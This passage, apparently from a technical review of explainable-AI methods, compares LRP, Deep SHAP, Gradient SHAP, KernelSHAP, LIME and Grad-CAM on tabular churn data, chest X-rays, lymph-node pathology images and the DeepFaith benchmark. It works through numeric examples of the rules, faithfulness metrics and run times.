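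LRP scores also depend on the software. Koenen and Wright found that packages gave clearly different results for the αβ rule in networks with biases, because they split the bias differently between the positive and negative parts. Anyone reporting LRP scores should name the package and the rule used for each layer, but Ullah and colleagues name neither for theirs.

### Why an input of zero gets no score

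Under the basic, ε, γ and αβ rules, an input of zero contributes nothing and so gets no relevance, whatever its weight. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) consider this reasonable when an input measures the presence of a visual feature, because a feature should count only if it is in the picture and the classifier responds to it.

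Table columns are often standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so zero stands for the average customer's value. Suppose customers with very low or very high monthly charges are both likely to leave, and the network adds the square of the standardised charge to its churn score. This adds 1 on average across all customers, but 0 for a customer with average charges, so the charges make this customer less likely to leave than most. SHAP with all customers as background data gives the charges a score of −1, but LRP gives them 0.

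For a simple linear effect, a score of zero at the mean is correct if the scores are meant to show how a customer differs from the average. But it can mislead anyone who reads the scores as a ranking of which columns the network uses, because even a column with a very strong effect scores close to zero for customers near its mean.

Absent categories have the same problem. The churn table stores contract type in three columns (monthly, one-year and two-year), with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Suppose the network subtracts 2 from the churn score for a two-year contract and ignores the other two columns. A customer with a monthly contract is at higher risk because the two-year contract is missing, but LRP gives all three columns zero relevance. If a quarter of the background customers have two-year contracts, SHAP gives the two-year column +0.5 for this customer.

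This makes one of Ullah and colleagues' examples hard to interpret. They read an LRP heatmap as showing that a customer was likely to leave partly because of having no phone service. But if the phone-service column held 0, the basic rule would have given it no relevance. They may have used a different rule, or the customer may have had phone service. The display could also explain the result, since they rescaled the heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, which turns a relevance of zero into a positive value when some scores are negative.

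The paper is also unclear about how the numerical columns were scaled. It describes them both as between 0 and 1 and as having zero mean and unit variance, which can't both be true. LRP would give no credit to a column's lowest value under the first scaling, or to its average value under the second.

The basic rule can give different scores for two networks that always make the same predictions. Suppose the company codes the third input in the worked example as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and a bias of −3 offsets the change. The output is still 1.5, but the third input now gets a relevance of 3 instead of 0, and the bias gets −3.

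The flat, w² and zᴮ rules can all credit an input of zero. However, the flat and w² rules ignore the input's value when they divide a neuron's relevance, so they explain poorly why one customer's values mattered. The zᴮ rule uses the value, and for a yes/no column with a range of 0 to 1, it can credit the absence of a category that would have lowered the neuron's output. But it also needs sensible limits for the input range. Unlike a pixel, a transaction amount may have no fixed range, and one extreme value can stretch the range and change every score. For most tables, a method that compares the row with real background rows works better.

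### Why the cost hardly depends on the number of columns

The formula for the basic rule can be rearranged as

Rᵢ = xᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (Rⱼ / zⱼ).

The forward pass supplies the inputs x and the totals z. In the backward pass, the program divides each neuron's relevance by its total, passes the results back through the weights, and multiplies the value that reaches each input by that input. For the neuron in the worked example, 1.5 / 1.5 is 1, multiplying by the weights gives 1, −0.5 and 3, and multiplying those by the inputs gives 2, −0.5 and 0.

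Each layer therefore needs about as much computation on the backward pass as on the forward pass, and the last step scores all the columns at once. The first layer is larger for a table with 1,000 columns than for one with 28, but LRP still needs only one forward and one backward pass. KernelSHAP's default for the 1,000-column table is 4,048 coalitions.

In a network whose only activation functions are ReLUs, and with ε small enough to ignore, the basic rule gives each column its gradient multiplied by its value, which is the same result as the method called gradient × input. An active neuron in such a network passes on its total z unchanged, and an inactive one passes on zero, so dividing an active neuron's relevance by z leaves the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues proved the equivalence in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based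 attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

For a ReLU network, basic LRP scores equal gradient × input, so ordinary gradient software can compute them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this avoids division, so no ε is needed for stability. But the scores can be noisy in deep networks, where gradients can change abruptly between similar inputs. The equivalence doesn't hold for the γ and αβ rules, or for some other activation functions.

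### Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP treat the network as a black box, so LRP is unsurprisingly faster. Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP are fairer comparisons because they also use the network's internals.

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which sends contributions backward much as LRP does but measures everything as a difference from a reference row. In the worked example, a reference with all three inputs equal to 1 gives the neuron an output of 3.5, so the real output of 1.5 is 2 lower. The first input is 1 above its reference and has a weight of 1, so it gets a score of 1. The second equals its reference and gets 0. The third is 1 below its reference and has a weight of 3, so it gets −3. The scores add up to −2, and the input of zero now has the largest score in magnitude.

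DeepLIFT's rescale rule handles each activation function by dividing the change in the neuron's output by the change in its total input, and using that ratio in place of the gradient. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately, so that effects that cancel out can still get scores.

Deep SHAP repeats DeepLIFT with many background rows and averages the results. A second reference of (0, 0, 0) would give the inputs contributions of 2, −0.5 and 0, so the averages over both references are 1.5, −0.25 and −1.5. They add up to −0.25, the difference between the real output and the average output for the two references.

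Gradient SHAP, also called expected gradients, picks a random background row and a random point on the straight line between it and the row being explained. It calculates the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the two rows, and averages the results over many draws. In the example, the gradient is the same along both lines, so with enough draws Gradient SHAP gives the same scores as Deep SHAP. In a deeper network, the two methods can give different scores, and both only approximate Shapley values.

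The table compares the methods for the 28 churn columns. The defaults for Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP come from Koenen and Wright's package.

| Method | Work for one row | Compares the row with | Can an input of zero get a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic or ε rule | One forward and one backward pass | Zero in every column | No |
| LRP, zᴮ rule at the input | One forward and one backward pass | The ends of each input's range | Yes |
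| Gradient SHAP | A forward and a backward pass for each of 50 draws | Background rows | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | About one forward and one backward pass for each of up to 100 background rows | Background rows | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | 2,104 coalitions for each background row | Background rows | Yes |

A small network can process 50 or 100 rows in one batch, so the extra passes may add little time. Ullah and colleagues could have run Deep SHAP on their networks, since Lundberg and Lee had proposed it three years earlier. LRP's speed advantage over Deep SHAP would probably have been much smaller.

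### Testing the scores against known effects

Koenen and Wright ran such a comparison on simulated tables in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). Each outcome was the sum of 12 columns' separate effects plus random noise, so they knew how much each column added in each row. They trained fully connected networks on the tables and measured the correlation between each column's scores and its true effects over 1,000 test rows, repeating each setting 200 times.

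For linear effects, the basic rule did almost as well as Deep SHAP and Gradient SHAP. For non-linear effects, its correlations were lower and varied more between networks. These correlations fell further when the researchers left the columns unscaled or divided them by their largest absolute value, because zero was then no longer a typical value. Storing categories as arbitrary whole numbers also made the scores worse. The αβ rule scored close to chance on non-linear effects. Deep SHAP, Gradient SHAP, and DeepLIFT with column means as its reference had high correlations throughout.

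Correlation is a lenient test for LRP because it doesn't change when a method adds the same amount to a column's score in every row. Measuring from zero instead of from the mean therefore didn't by itself lower LRP's correlation.

A second simulation used 20 columns, of which only ten affected the outcome. The researchers checked whether those ten had the largest absolute scores in each row. Plain gradients, not multiplied by the inputs, identified the ten columns almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, although they had failed to track the size of the effects in the first simulation. Among the other methods, Deep SHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable. It beat the model-agnostic SHAP estimator and, when the training set was large, also beat plain gradients on non-linear effects. The basic LRP rule again had trouble with non-linear effects. DeepLIFT with a single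 average row did noticeably worse than Deep SHAP, so using many background rows helped, although it had made little difference in the first simulation.

These results favour Deep SHAP for tables, but the simulations were simple. Their columns were uncorrelated and didn't interact, whereas contract types, charges and services in real churn data depend on one another. The explanations were also compared with the true effects in the simulated data, but an explanation should describe the network, which may have learned some of those effects badly.

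Koenen and Wright conclude that different reference values cause most of the disagreement between methods. When LRP and SHAP conflict, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same output number for the same input parts, and then comparing how they handle missing values, before treating the conflict as an error in either method. It is easy to choose the wrong output in a churn network with one neuron for "leaves" and one for "stays". A column that raises both scores equally gets positive relevance for "leaves", although it has no effect on the probability. Starting LRP from the difference between the two scores avoids this.

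LRP is a sensible choice for a live fraud system that must explain each alert immediately, if the reference is zero and the effects are close to linear. Otherwise, Deep SHAP with a modest set of background rows is usually worth the extra computation. In the simulations, LRP performed best with standardised columns and one yes/no column per category.

On the fraud table, however, no method can give an investigator a readable reason. To protect customers, the data's publishers replaced 28 of the 30 columns with principal components, which are mixtures of the original columns. An explanation can include component V11 or V4, but not the merchant or country.

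### Why Grad-CAM doesn't suit tables

Grad-CAM can't explain a fully connected network, which has no feature maps. The networks in the churn study are convolutional, so Grad-CAM could run on them and produce a heatmap across the table's columns.

A Grad-CAM heatmap of the churn table would be hard to use. Convolutional networks work well on images because neighbouring pixels are related, and *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) describes tables as a fundamentally different problem. The order of the churn columns is arbitrary, but if "senior citizen" is next to "paperless billing", the same filter covers both. With three layers of filters that each span three positions, one cell of the last feature map depends on seven columns. Grad-CAM would highlight the group without showing which column mattered, and training on a different column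 order would change the groups.

LRP continues through those layers to the individual columns, so it can distinguish neighbouring columns that share a filter. The arbitrary column order can still affect what the network learns, but the explanation has one score per column.

Grad-CAM makes more sense when the order of the inputs is meaningful and neighbouring values are related, as in hourly measurements or a spectrum. Mckeever and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to explain predictions from several time series. With such data, a bright stretch of the heatmap can correspond to a particular afternoon.

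## A convolutional network on medical images: Grad-CAM beside the other three

Each region of a Grad-CAM heatmap on a chest X-ray corresponds to a part of the body. *SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) applied LIME, KernelSHAP, Grad-CAM and LRP to the same X-ray classifier and compared the heatmaps with outlines that radiologists had drawn.

The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, trained on 223,414 X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a separate probability for each of 14 labels, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The test set had 234 X-rays. The outlines came from CheXlocalize, a companion dataset in which two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding.

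### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM explains one class score, taken before the network turns it into a probability, in five steps.

1. Choose a convolutional layer and record its feature maps during the forward pass.
2. Calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and average the gradients within each map. The average is that map's weight.
3. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
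4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, interpolating between cells.

If y is the class score, Aᵏ is feature map k and Z is the number of cells in a map, then

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

For example, a layer might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 4 at top left, the second has a 2 at bottom right, and all the other cells are 0. If the weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum has a 2 at top left and a −2 at bottom right. Step 4 removes the −2, which leaves only the 2 at top left.

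Removing negative values from the heatmap helps Grad-CAM locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out this step, the localisation error on a large set of photographs rose from about 60% to 75%. But a doctor may also want to know what counted against a diagnosis. To show this, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 1, and the heatmap shows a single 2 at the bottom right.

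"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" recommends the last convolutional layer because it responds to large structures, such as parts of objects, and still records where they are. Localisation got steadily worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. In a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the feature map's grid size changed. Two Grad-CAM maps of the same network can therefore differ because they come from different layers, so a report should name the layer.

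Grad-CAM's backward pass only has to reach the chosen layer. In a DenseNet-121, very little of the network comes after the last convolutional layer, so the heatmap takes hardly more computation than the prediction. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a study of brain-tumour scans, ran Grad-CAM on all 165 test images that had an expert outline. It ran LIME on only 20 of them because of the computation required, even with just 300 altered copies per image.

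### Lesions smaller than a cell

A DenseNet-121 reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid at its last layer, so each cell stands for 32 by 32 pixels. A chest X-ray typically covers about 35 by 43 cm, which makes each cell about 5 by 6 cm. A lung nodule 1 cm across fills about 3% of a cell. Grad-CAM can highlight the cell but can't show where in it the nodule is. The map is built from only 49 values, although the interpolation in step 5 makes it look smooth and detailed.

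This affects the usual measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the heatmap and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. Even when Grad-CAM highlights the right cell and nothing else, the IoU for the nodule is only about 0.03.

As in the churn network, each cell also depends on neighbouring positions, so a bright cell may partly reflect something beside it.

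An earlier layer with a 14 by 14 grid would have cells of 16 by 16 pixels, but its features are less specific to the diagnosis. Even this grid can be too coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps missed bicycles in a photograph, probably because the frames were thin.

### When averaging the gradients goes wrong

Averaging the gradients within a feature map loses nothing if they are all equal. They are equal when a network ends in global average pooling, which replaces each final feature map with its mean, followed by a single layer that computes the class score as a weighted sum of those means. DenseNets and ResNets normally end this way. In such a network, a small increase in any cell of a given feature map has the same effect on the score. Before step 4, the values in the Grad-CAM map add up to the class score minus the bias, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score by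 cell.

VGG-16 instead passes the cells to fully connected layers, which can give each position a different weight. The next table keeps the same two feature maps and average gradients, but the gradients now vary between cells.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map, values | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First map, gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second map, values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
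| Second map, gradients | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM before step 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If a single layer with no bias computes the score from these cells, the score is 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. The whole score comes from the bottom right, but Grad-CAM highlights the top left.

HiResCAM corrects this by multiplying each value by its own gradient before adding up the maps. Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that the result matches the calculation of the class score if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the user chooses the last convolutional layer. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map if the network uses global average pooling. Neither method has this guarantee with several fully connected layers.

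The error also occurs in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a version of VGG-16 that can't use the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. They fixed at zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The correct label was still among the network's top five for 87% of images, but Grad-CAM highlighted places in the unused bottom rows.

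Grad-CAM can make a sound medical model look faulty. Draelos and Carin show CT scans in which a network detected two lung abnormalities. Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Overlap with an outline won't necessarily reveal the problem. Draelos and Carin tested a ResNet-34 on photographs, modified to end in one fully connected layer without pooling so that HiResCAM was exact and Grad-CAM wasn't. Grad-CAM still had the higher average IoU, 31.8% against 29.1%, apparently because its larger, rounder highlights covered more of the object. They argue against using IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct.

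HiResCAM isn't always the better choice outside the networks that its proof covers. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in order of their scores and measured the average confidence that remained, where lower is better. On their vision transformer, the average was 0.336 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.417 with HiResCAM's.

### Regions, pixels and superpixels

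On the same 224 by 224 X-ray, the four methods produce very different kinds of map.

| Method | Number of scores | Evidence against the class | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 49 | Removed | Soft, rounded regions |
| LRP | 50,176, one per pixel | Negative scores, depending on the rule | Fine lines or speckle |
| LIME | One per superpixel, often about 50 | Negative scores | Patches with sharp edges |
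| KernelSHAP | One per superpixel | Negative scores | Patches with sharp edges |

If LIME divides the image into 50 superpixels, each covers about 1,000 pixels on average, nearly the same as a Grad-CAM cell. The LIME map looks more precise because its superpixels follow edges in the image, but it gives no more detail about which pixels mattered.

LRP is the only one of the four that can separate a thin line from its surroundings at this resolution. That detail is useful only if the scores are right, and LRP's maps often have little in common with Grad-CAM's. *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* (Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 10% of pixels from each method on photographs of cats and dogs. For VGG-16, the median IoU between the LRP and Grad-CAM pixels was 0.13, compared with about 0.05 for two random selections.

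Chakraborty and colleagues then blacked out those pixels and measured accuracy again. On VGG-16, it fell to 34.7% without Grad-CAM's pixels and 72.5% without LIME's. On a small convolutional network, the order reversed, with accuracy falling to 75.7% without Grad-CAM's pixels and 43.9% without LIME's. A ranking of methods on one network may therefore not hold on another, even with the same images.

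### Superpixels and fill-in colours

Unlike Grad-CAM and LRP, LIME and KernelSHAP require the user to choose how to divide the image and what to put in place of a hidden patch. A large superpixel can merge a nodule with part of a rib, just as SLIC merged codes with the surrounding paper in the scanned documents. Hiding a very small superpixel may not change the prediction measurably.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared two ways of dividing images of lymph-node tissue for LIME. One averaged the results of three superpixel algorithms and the other added up the results of seven square grids, from 9 to 576 squares. On the most accurate network, their IoU with pathologists' outlines was 0.49 and 0.44. The squares cut across tissue boundaries, but they don't require any tuning and have the same positions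 in every image. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) also reports different scores for versions of SHAP that divide the same images differently.

The fill-in colour can matter even more. Air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray, while fluid or pus in the airspaces makes it look grey. Doctors call such a grey area a lung opacity. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.80 probability of lung opacity, and we hide one patch at a time.

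| Hidden patch | Probability with black fill | Probability with grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| The opacity | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Healthy lung | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With black fill, the opacity accounts for 0.50 of the probability and the healthy lung for none of it. With grey fill, the opacity seems almost irrelevant because one grey patch has replaced another. The healthy lung now counts as evidence against the diagnosis because covering it in grey creates a second opacity.

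By default, the LIME library fills each patch with its own average colour, which would hardly change an evenly grey opacity. Alam and colleagues used standard settings for all four methods, so the default fill may have weakened their LIME scores. Running LIME or KernelSHAP with two different fills is a simple check. If a patch's score changes sign, the explanation depends on the fill as well as on the network.

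Poolpol and colleagues measured how much an unnatural fill can hide the difference between removing patches in Grad-CAM's order and in a random order. When they replaced patches with a value far darker than anything in the scans, the average remaining confidence was 0.347 with Grad-CAM's order and 0.355 with a random order. With the darkest value in each scan, the figures were 0.323 and 0.476. The extreme fill apparently disrupted the network so much that the order hardly mattered. Such a fill could hide differences between superpixels in LIME and KernelSHAP for the same reason.

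LIME also has a problem when the evidence fills the whole image. Da Silva found that LIME's scores were low on tissue images made up entirely of tumour. If the network can recognise a tumour from any visible patch, hiding some patches doesn't change the prediction. KernelSHAP would still have to divide the full difference between the prediction and the background prediction among the patches. With four identical patches and a difference of 0.9, each would get 0.225.

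### Results on the chest X-rays

Alam and colleagues turned each heatmap into a highlighted area with Otsu's method, which chooses the cut-off that best separates bright pixels from dark ones, and calculated the area's IoU with the radiologists' outlines. They also reported a hit rate, based on whether a single representative point fell in the right area. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 1,000 samples per image.

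| Method | Best average IoU for any finding | Hit rate, enlarged heart | Hit rate, lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.225 (fluid in the lungs) | 0.311 | 0.089 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.301 (collapsed lung) | 0.193 | 0.079 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 (enlarged heart) | 0.176 | 0.024 |
| LRP | 0.178 (widened centre of the chest) | 0.706 | 0.346 |

The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM measured best, because its IoU was the most even across findings, and that LIME's maps looked the most medically sensible. KernelSHAP had the highest IoU for one finding but scored zero on several others, and it sometimes highlighted shoulders, the neck or almost the whole image. No radiologist judged the heatmaps, so the researchers alone decided which ones made medical sense.

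LRP's high hit rates are misleading. Its highlighted areas covered entire images in the examples shown, and Alam and colleagues attribute the hits to this. But they define a hit as the heatmap's most representative point lying inside the radiologists' outline, and covering more of the image wouldn't help with that. Their explanation makes sense only if they instead checked whether the radiologists' point lay inside the highlighted area. A map that highlights the whole image also has an IoU equal to the finding's share of the image, so LRP's IoU of 0.178 may mostly reflect the size of the finding.

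The result is weak evidence about LRP in general because the study's formula is the basic rule, which is a poor choice for convolutional layers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* reports that LRP has outperformed Grad-CAM in some settings on networks that classify whole tissue slides from many small patches.

Some of the low scores may come from the classifier. Its ROC-AUC was 0.91 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.51 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.53 for atelectasis (partial lung collapse), where guessing would score 0.5. If the network can't recognise a finding, a faithful heatmap wouldn't be expected to highlight it. There were also few cases. KernelSHAP's best result came from at most eight X-rays, and the test set had only one lung lesion, for which all four methods scored zero.

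An IoU between 0.2 and 0.3 is still better than it looks. *AtomEx* (2026) used the same radiologists' outlines with a different network. For fluid around the lungs, Grad-CAM and three other methods had an IoU of 0.21 to 0.25, 2.5 to 3 times that of a box in the centre of the image. The same comparison would have made the 2023 scores easier to interpret, especially for the heart, which a central box would often overlap.

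Other X-ray studies differ on how far to trust these maps. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) found that LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM agreed little with one another and often missed the abnormalities that radiologists had marked. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reported better results for classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Their heatmaps overlapped the findings more than shifted and random boxes did. They also passed tests that compared them with radiologists' outlines and with the effect of covering small patches of the image.

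### A newer comparison on lymph nodes

da Silva's study is more informative about faithfulness, although it leaves out LRP. It used three convolutional networks that detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue images of 96 by 96 pixels, with pathologists' outlines for 2,847 of them. Besides the IoU, da Silva measured the average drop in the predicted probability as the highest-scoring pixels were replaced with the image's mean value. The table gives the IoU for the most accurate network, EfficientNetB3, and the average drop over all three.

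| Method | IoU | Average drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| LIME, three superpixel algorithms | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant that gives some cells more influence than others when it calculates a map's weight. Its maps overlapped best with the outlines, but Deep SHAP had the largest drop, so the most faithful method by this test was not the best at localisation. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* (2026) found a similar difference on brain scans, where Grad-CAM concentrated most on the tumour but LIME had a slightly larger deletion drop.

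da Silva partly blames Grad-CAM's coarse grid for its low scores. But Grad-CAM++ uses the same grid, so the difference between them must come from the weights. One of the three networks, ResNet50, normally ends in global average pooling, which makes the plain Grad-CAM map an exact breakdown of the score by cell. On that network, Grad-CAM++ still had the higher IoU, 0.48 against 0.36, which isn't evidence that it explains the network better. Its larger drop in probability is stronger evidence, but da Silva gives only the average over the three networks.

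The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between a network's ROC-AUC and the IoU of its heatmaps, and recommends improving the classifier to get better explanations. The 15 averages in its table give a correlation of only about 0.50, and they come from three networks. The IoU figures exclude misclassified images and heatmaps that highlighted less than 5% of the image, so they are probably higher than a pathologist would see in practice.

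The methods differ enough in speed to affect how a hospital could use them. A slide can contain 10,000 to 50,000 of these small images. Explaining all of them on one graphics processor would take 10 to 50 minutes with Grad-CAM++, 39 to 197 hours with Deep SHAP and up to 440 hours with the slower version of LIME. da Silva suggests running Grad-CAM++ on every image that the network labels as cancer and Deep SHAP only on doubtful ones, such as those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Nobody has tested this arrangement with pathologists.

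## Twelve tasks timed and scored: speed against faithfulness

In da Silva's tests on lymph-node images, Deep SHAP caused the largest drop in the prediction but took over 200 times as long as Grad-CAM++. This might suggest that faithful explanations need more computing. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) provide a wider test in *DeepFaith*, where they timed existing methods on twelve tasks and ranked them on ten measures of faithfulness.

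Six of the twelve tasks use images. They pair two datasets, ImageNet photographs and OCT retinal scans, with three networks: the convolutional ResNet50 and EfficientNet-b0, and the vision transformer DeiT. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches. Two tasks use small tables. In one, a network predicts a person's age group from eight health-survey columns, and in the other it predicts a wholesale client's sales channel from seven columns of spending. The other four tasks use text.

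### Deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation

Deletion removes an input's parts one after another, starting with the highest score, and averages the predictions after each step. For n parts,

deletion = (1/n) Σ f(x without its i highest-scoring parts), for i = 1 to n.

A low value is good, because the prediction should fall early if the top-ranked parts matter most. Insertion starts from an empty input, such as a blurred or blank image, and restores the parts in the same order:

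insertion = (1/n) Σ f(empty input with the i highest-scoring parts restored), for i = 1 to n.

Here a high value is good.

Suppose a network gives a retinal scan a 0.90 probability of disease, and an attribution ranks its four patches A, B, C, D.

| Step | Deleting A, B, C, D | Deleting D, C, B, A | Inserting A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
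| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

An attribution with the reverse ranking would get a deletion score of 0.61 instead of 0.23, so the measure clearly prefers the first one.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Faithfulness correlation also uses their size. It removes various subsets S of the parts and compares the total score of each subset with the drop in the prediction:

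faithfulness correlation = correlation between Σ sᵢ (over the parts i in S) and f(x) − f(x without S).

In the example, removing patch A alone lowers the prediction by 0.40, removing D alone leaves it unchanged, removing A and B together lowers it by 0.70, and removing C and D together lowers it by 0.05. If patches A to D have scores of 0.50, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, the summed scores of the removed patches have a correlation of 0.995 with these drops. Scores of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 put the patches in the same order, so the deletion score is identical, but the correlation is only 0.38.

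Guo and colleagues estimated the correlation from 50 subsets per photograph, 100 per retinal scan and 30 per table row. For the deletion test, they removed 3,136 elements of an image at a time. If those elements were pixels, a 224 by 224 image would be gone in 16 steps, and the order of pixels within a step would not affect the result.

### Times with ten altered images

The next table gives the times for one image and the average rank over the ten measures, where 1 is the best of 15. The DeiT column gives the values for the retinal scans first, then those for ImageNet.

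| Method | Milliseconds per image | Rank, convolutional networks | Rank, DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4–14 | 6.6–8.2 | 8.6; 11.9 |
| LRP | 7–18 | 4.5–5.4 | 12.0; 10.2 |
| Deep SHAP | 14–98 | 5.6–9.3 | 6.9; 7.5 |
| Gradient SHAP | 58–128 | 6.4–9.5 | 6.9; 7.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 63–72 | 5.9–12.1 | 4.2; 7.0 |
| LIME | 93–146 | 6.6–9.9 | 12.3; 10.7 |

LIME and KernelSHAP look surprisingly fast because each used only ten altered images per explanation. The usual defaults are 1,000 for LIME and 2,440 for KernelSHAP with 196 patches.

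If run time grows in proportion to the number of altered images, KernelSHAP would take an estimated 6 to 7 seconds with 1,000 images, and LIME an estimated 9 to 15 seconds. With ten altered images, KernelSHAP took 5 to 17 times as long as Grad-CAM on the same task, so with 1,000 it would take roughly 500 to 1,700 times as long.

The estimates may be too high. KernelSHAP's time hardly changed between networks, while most other methods' times did, so much of it is probably software overhead. If part of that overhead is fixed, that part won't grow with the number of altered images. Larger batches would also reduce the time, since the software processed only five altered images at once.

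The small budget also affects the ranks. Ten altered images are far too few to determine 196 scores, so the result depends mainly on which ten the program drew and how it chose among the possible fits. Most users would want a bigger budget, which would make LIME and KernelSHAP slower and probably more faithful than the table shows.

### Slower methods did not rank reliably better

LRP was among the faster methods and had the best ranks of the six on convolutional networks. On DeiT it was still fast but ranked near the bottom, because its rules need changing for transformers. KernelSHAP took about the same time on every image task, but its rank varied from 4.2 to 12.1.

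The other methods in the study don't show a trade-off either. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that needs a forward pass for each feature map, was by far the slowest at 0.6 to 4.2 seconds, with middling ranks of 5.8 to 7.9. Gradient × input took under 4 milliseconds and ranked anywhere from 5.3 to 12.9. Across the 14 existing methods, the rank correlation between time and average rank, calculated from the published figures, ranges from −0.01 to −0.39 on the six image tasks. Negative values mean slower methods did slightly better, but with 14 methods, chance often produces correlations of this size.

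The results for tables are just as mixed. Ranks here are out of nine.

| Method | Age group: ms | Age group: rank | Wholesale: ms | Wholesale: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP | 0.33 | 4.7 | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 4.4 | 0.19 | 2.3 |
| LIME | 16.1 | 4.7 | 22.4 | 2.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 37.6 | 3.9 | 49.4 | 8.9 |

On the wholesale table, DeepLIFT and LIME had similar ranks, although LIME took over 100 times as long. KernelSHAP took longest and came last.

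KernelSHAP's last place is weak evidence of how the method performs in normal use. A table with seven columns has only 128 coalitions, and KernelSHAP tests them all by default. Here it tested only ten and had to estimate the rest. Scaling up the published time in proportion gives about 0.6 seconds for all 128 coalitions, and about 1 second for the 256 coalitions of the eight-column table. Both figures are probably too high. DeepLIFT ran the same small network forwards and backwards in under 0.3 milliseconds, so very little of KernelSHAP's time can have been spent on the ten predictions. Gradient SHAP was also limited to five draws, compared with a default of 50 in Koenen and Wright's package.

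The age-group ranks deserve even less weight, because a rank of 2.8 or 4.7 reflects tiny differences between methods that all failed the deletion test. All eight existing methods had the same deletion score, 0.875, and removing the columns they ranked highest raised the prediction slightly on average. Their insertion scores ranged only from 0.814 to 0.821.

### Ten measures that are not independent

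The average over ten measures is less thorough than it sounds because three of them are almost the same measurement. Region perturbation averages the drop in the prediction as the top-ranked parts are removed, while deletion averages the prediction that remains. For DeiT on the retinal scans, the two scores sum to between 0.994 and 0.999 for every method. Iterative removal of features, which averages the relative drop, differs from region perturbation by at most 0.006.

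The average rank therefore counts deletion three times. KernelSHAP came first on all three of these measures for DeiT on the retinal scans, but tenth on faithfulness correlation. Its average of 4.2, the best of any existing method on that task, is due in large part to the triple counting. It is also odd that ten altered images were enough to beat every other method on deletion. A random ranking of the patches would have shown how good a score is possible by chance, but Guo and colleagues didn't include one.

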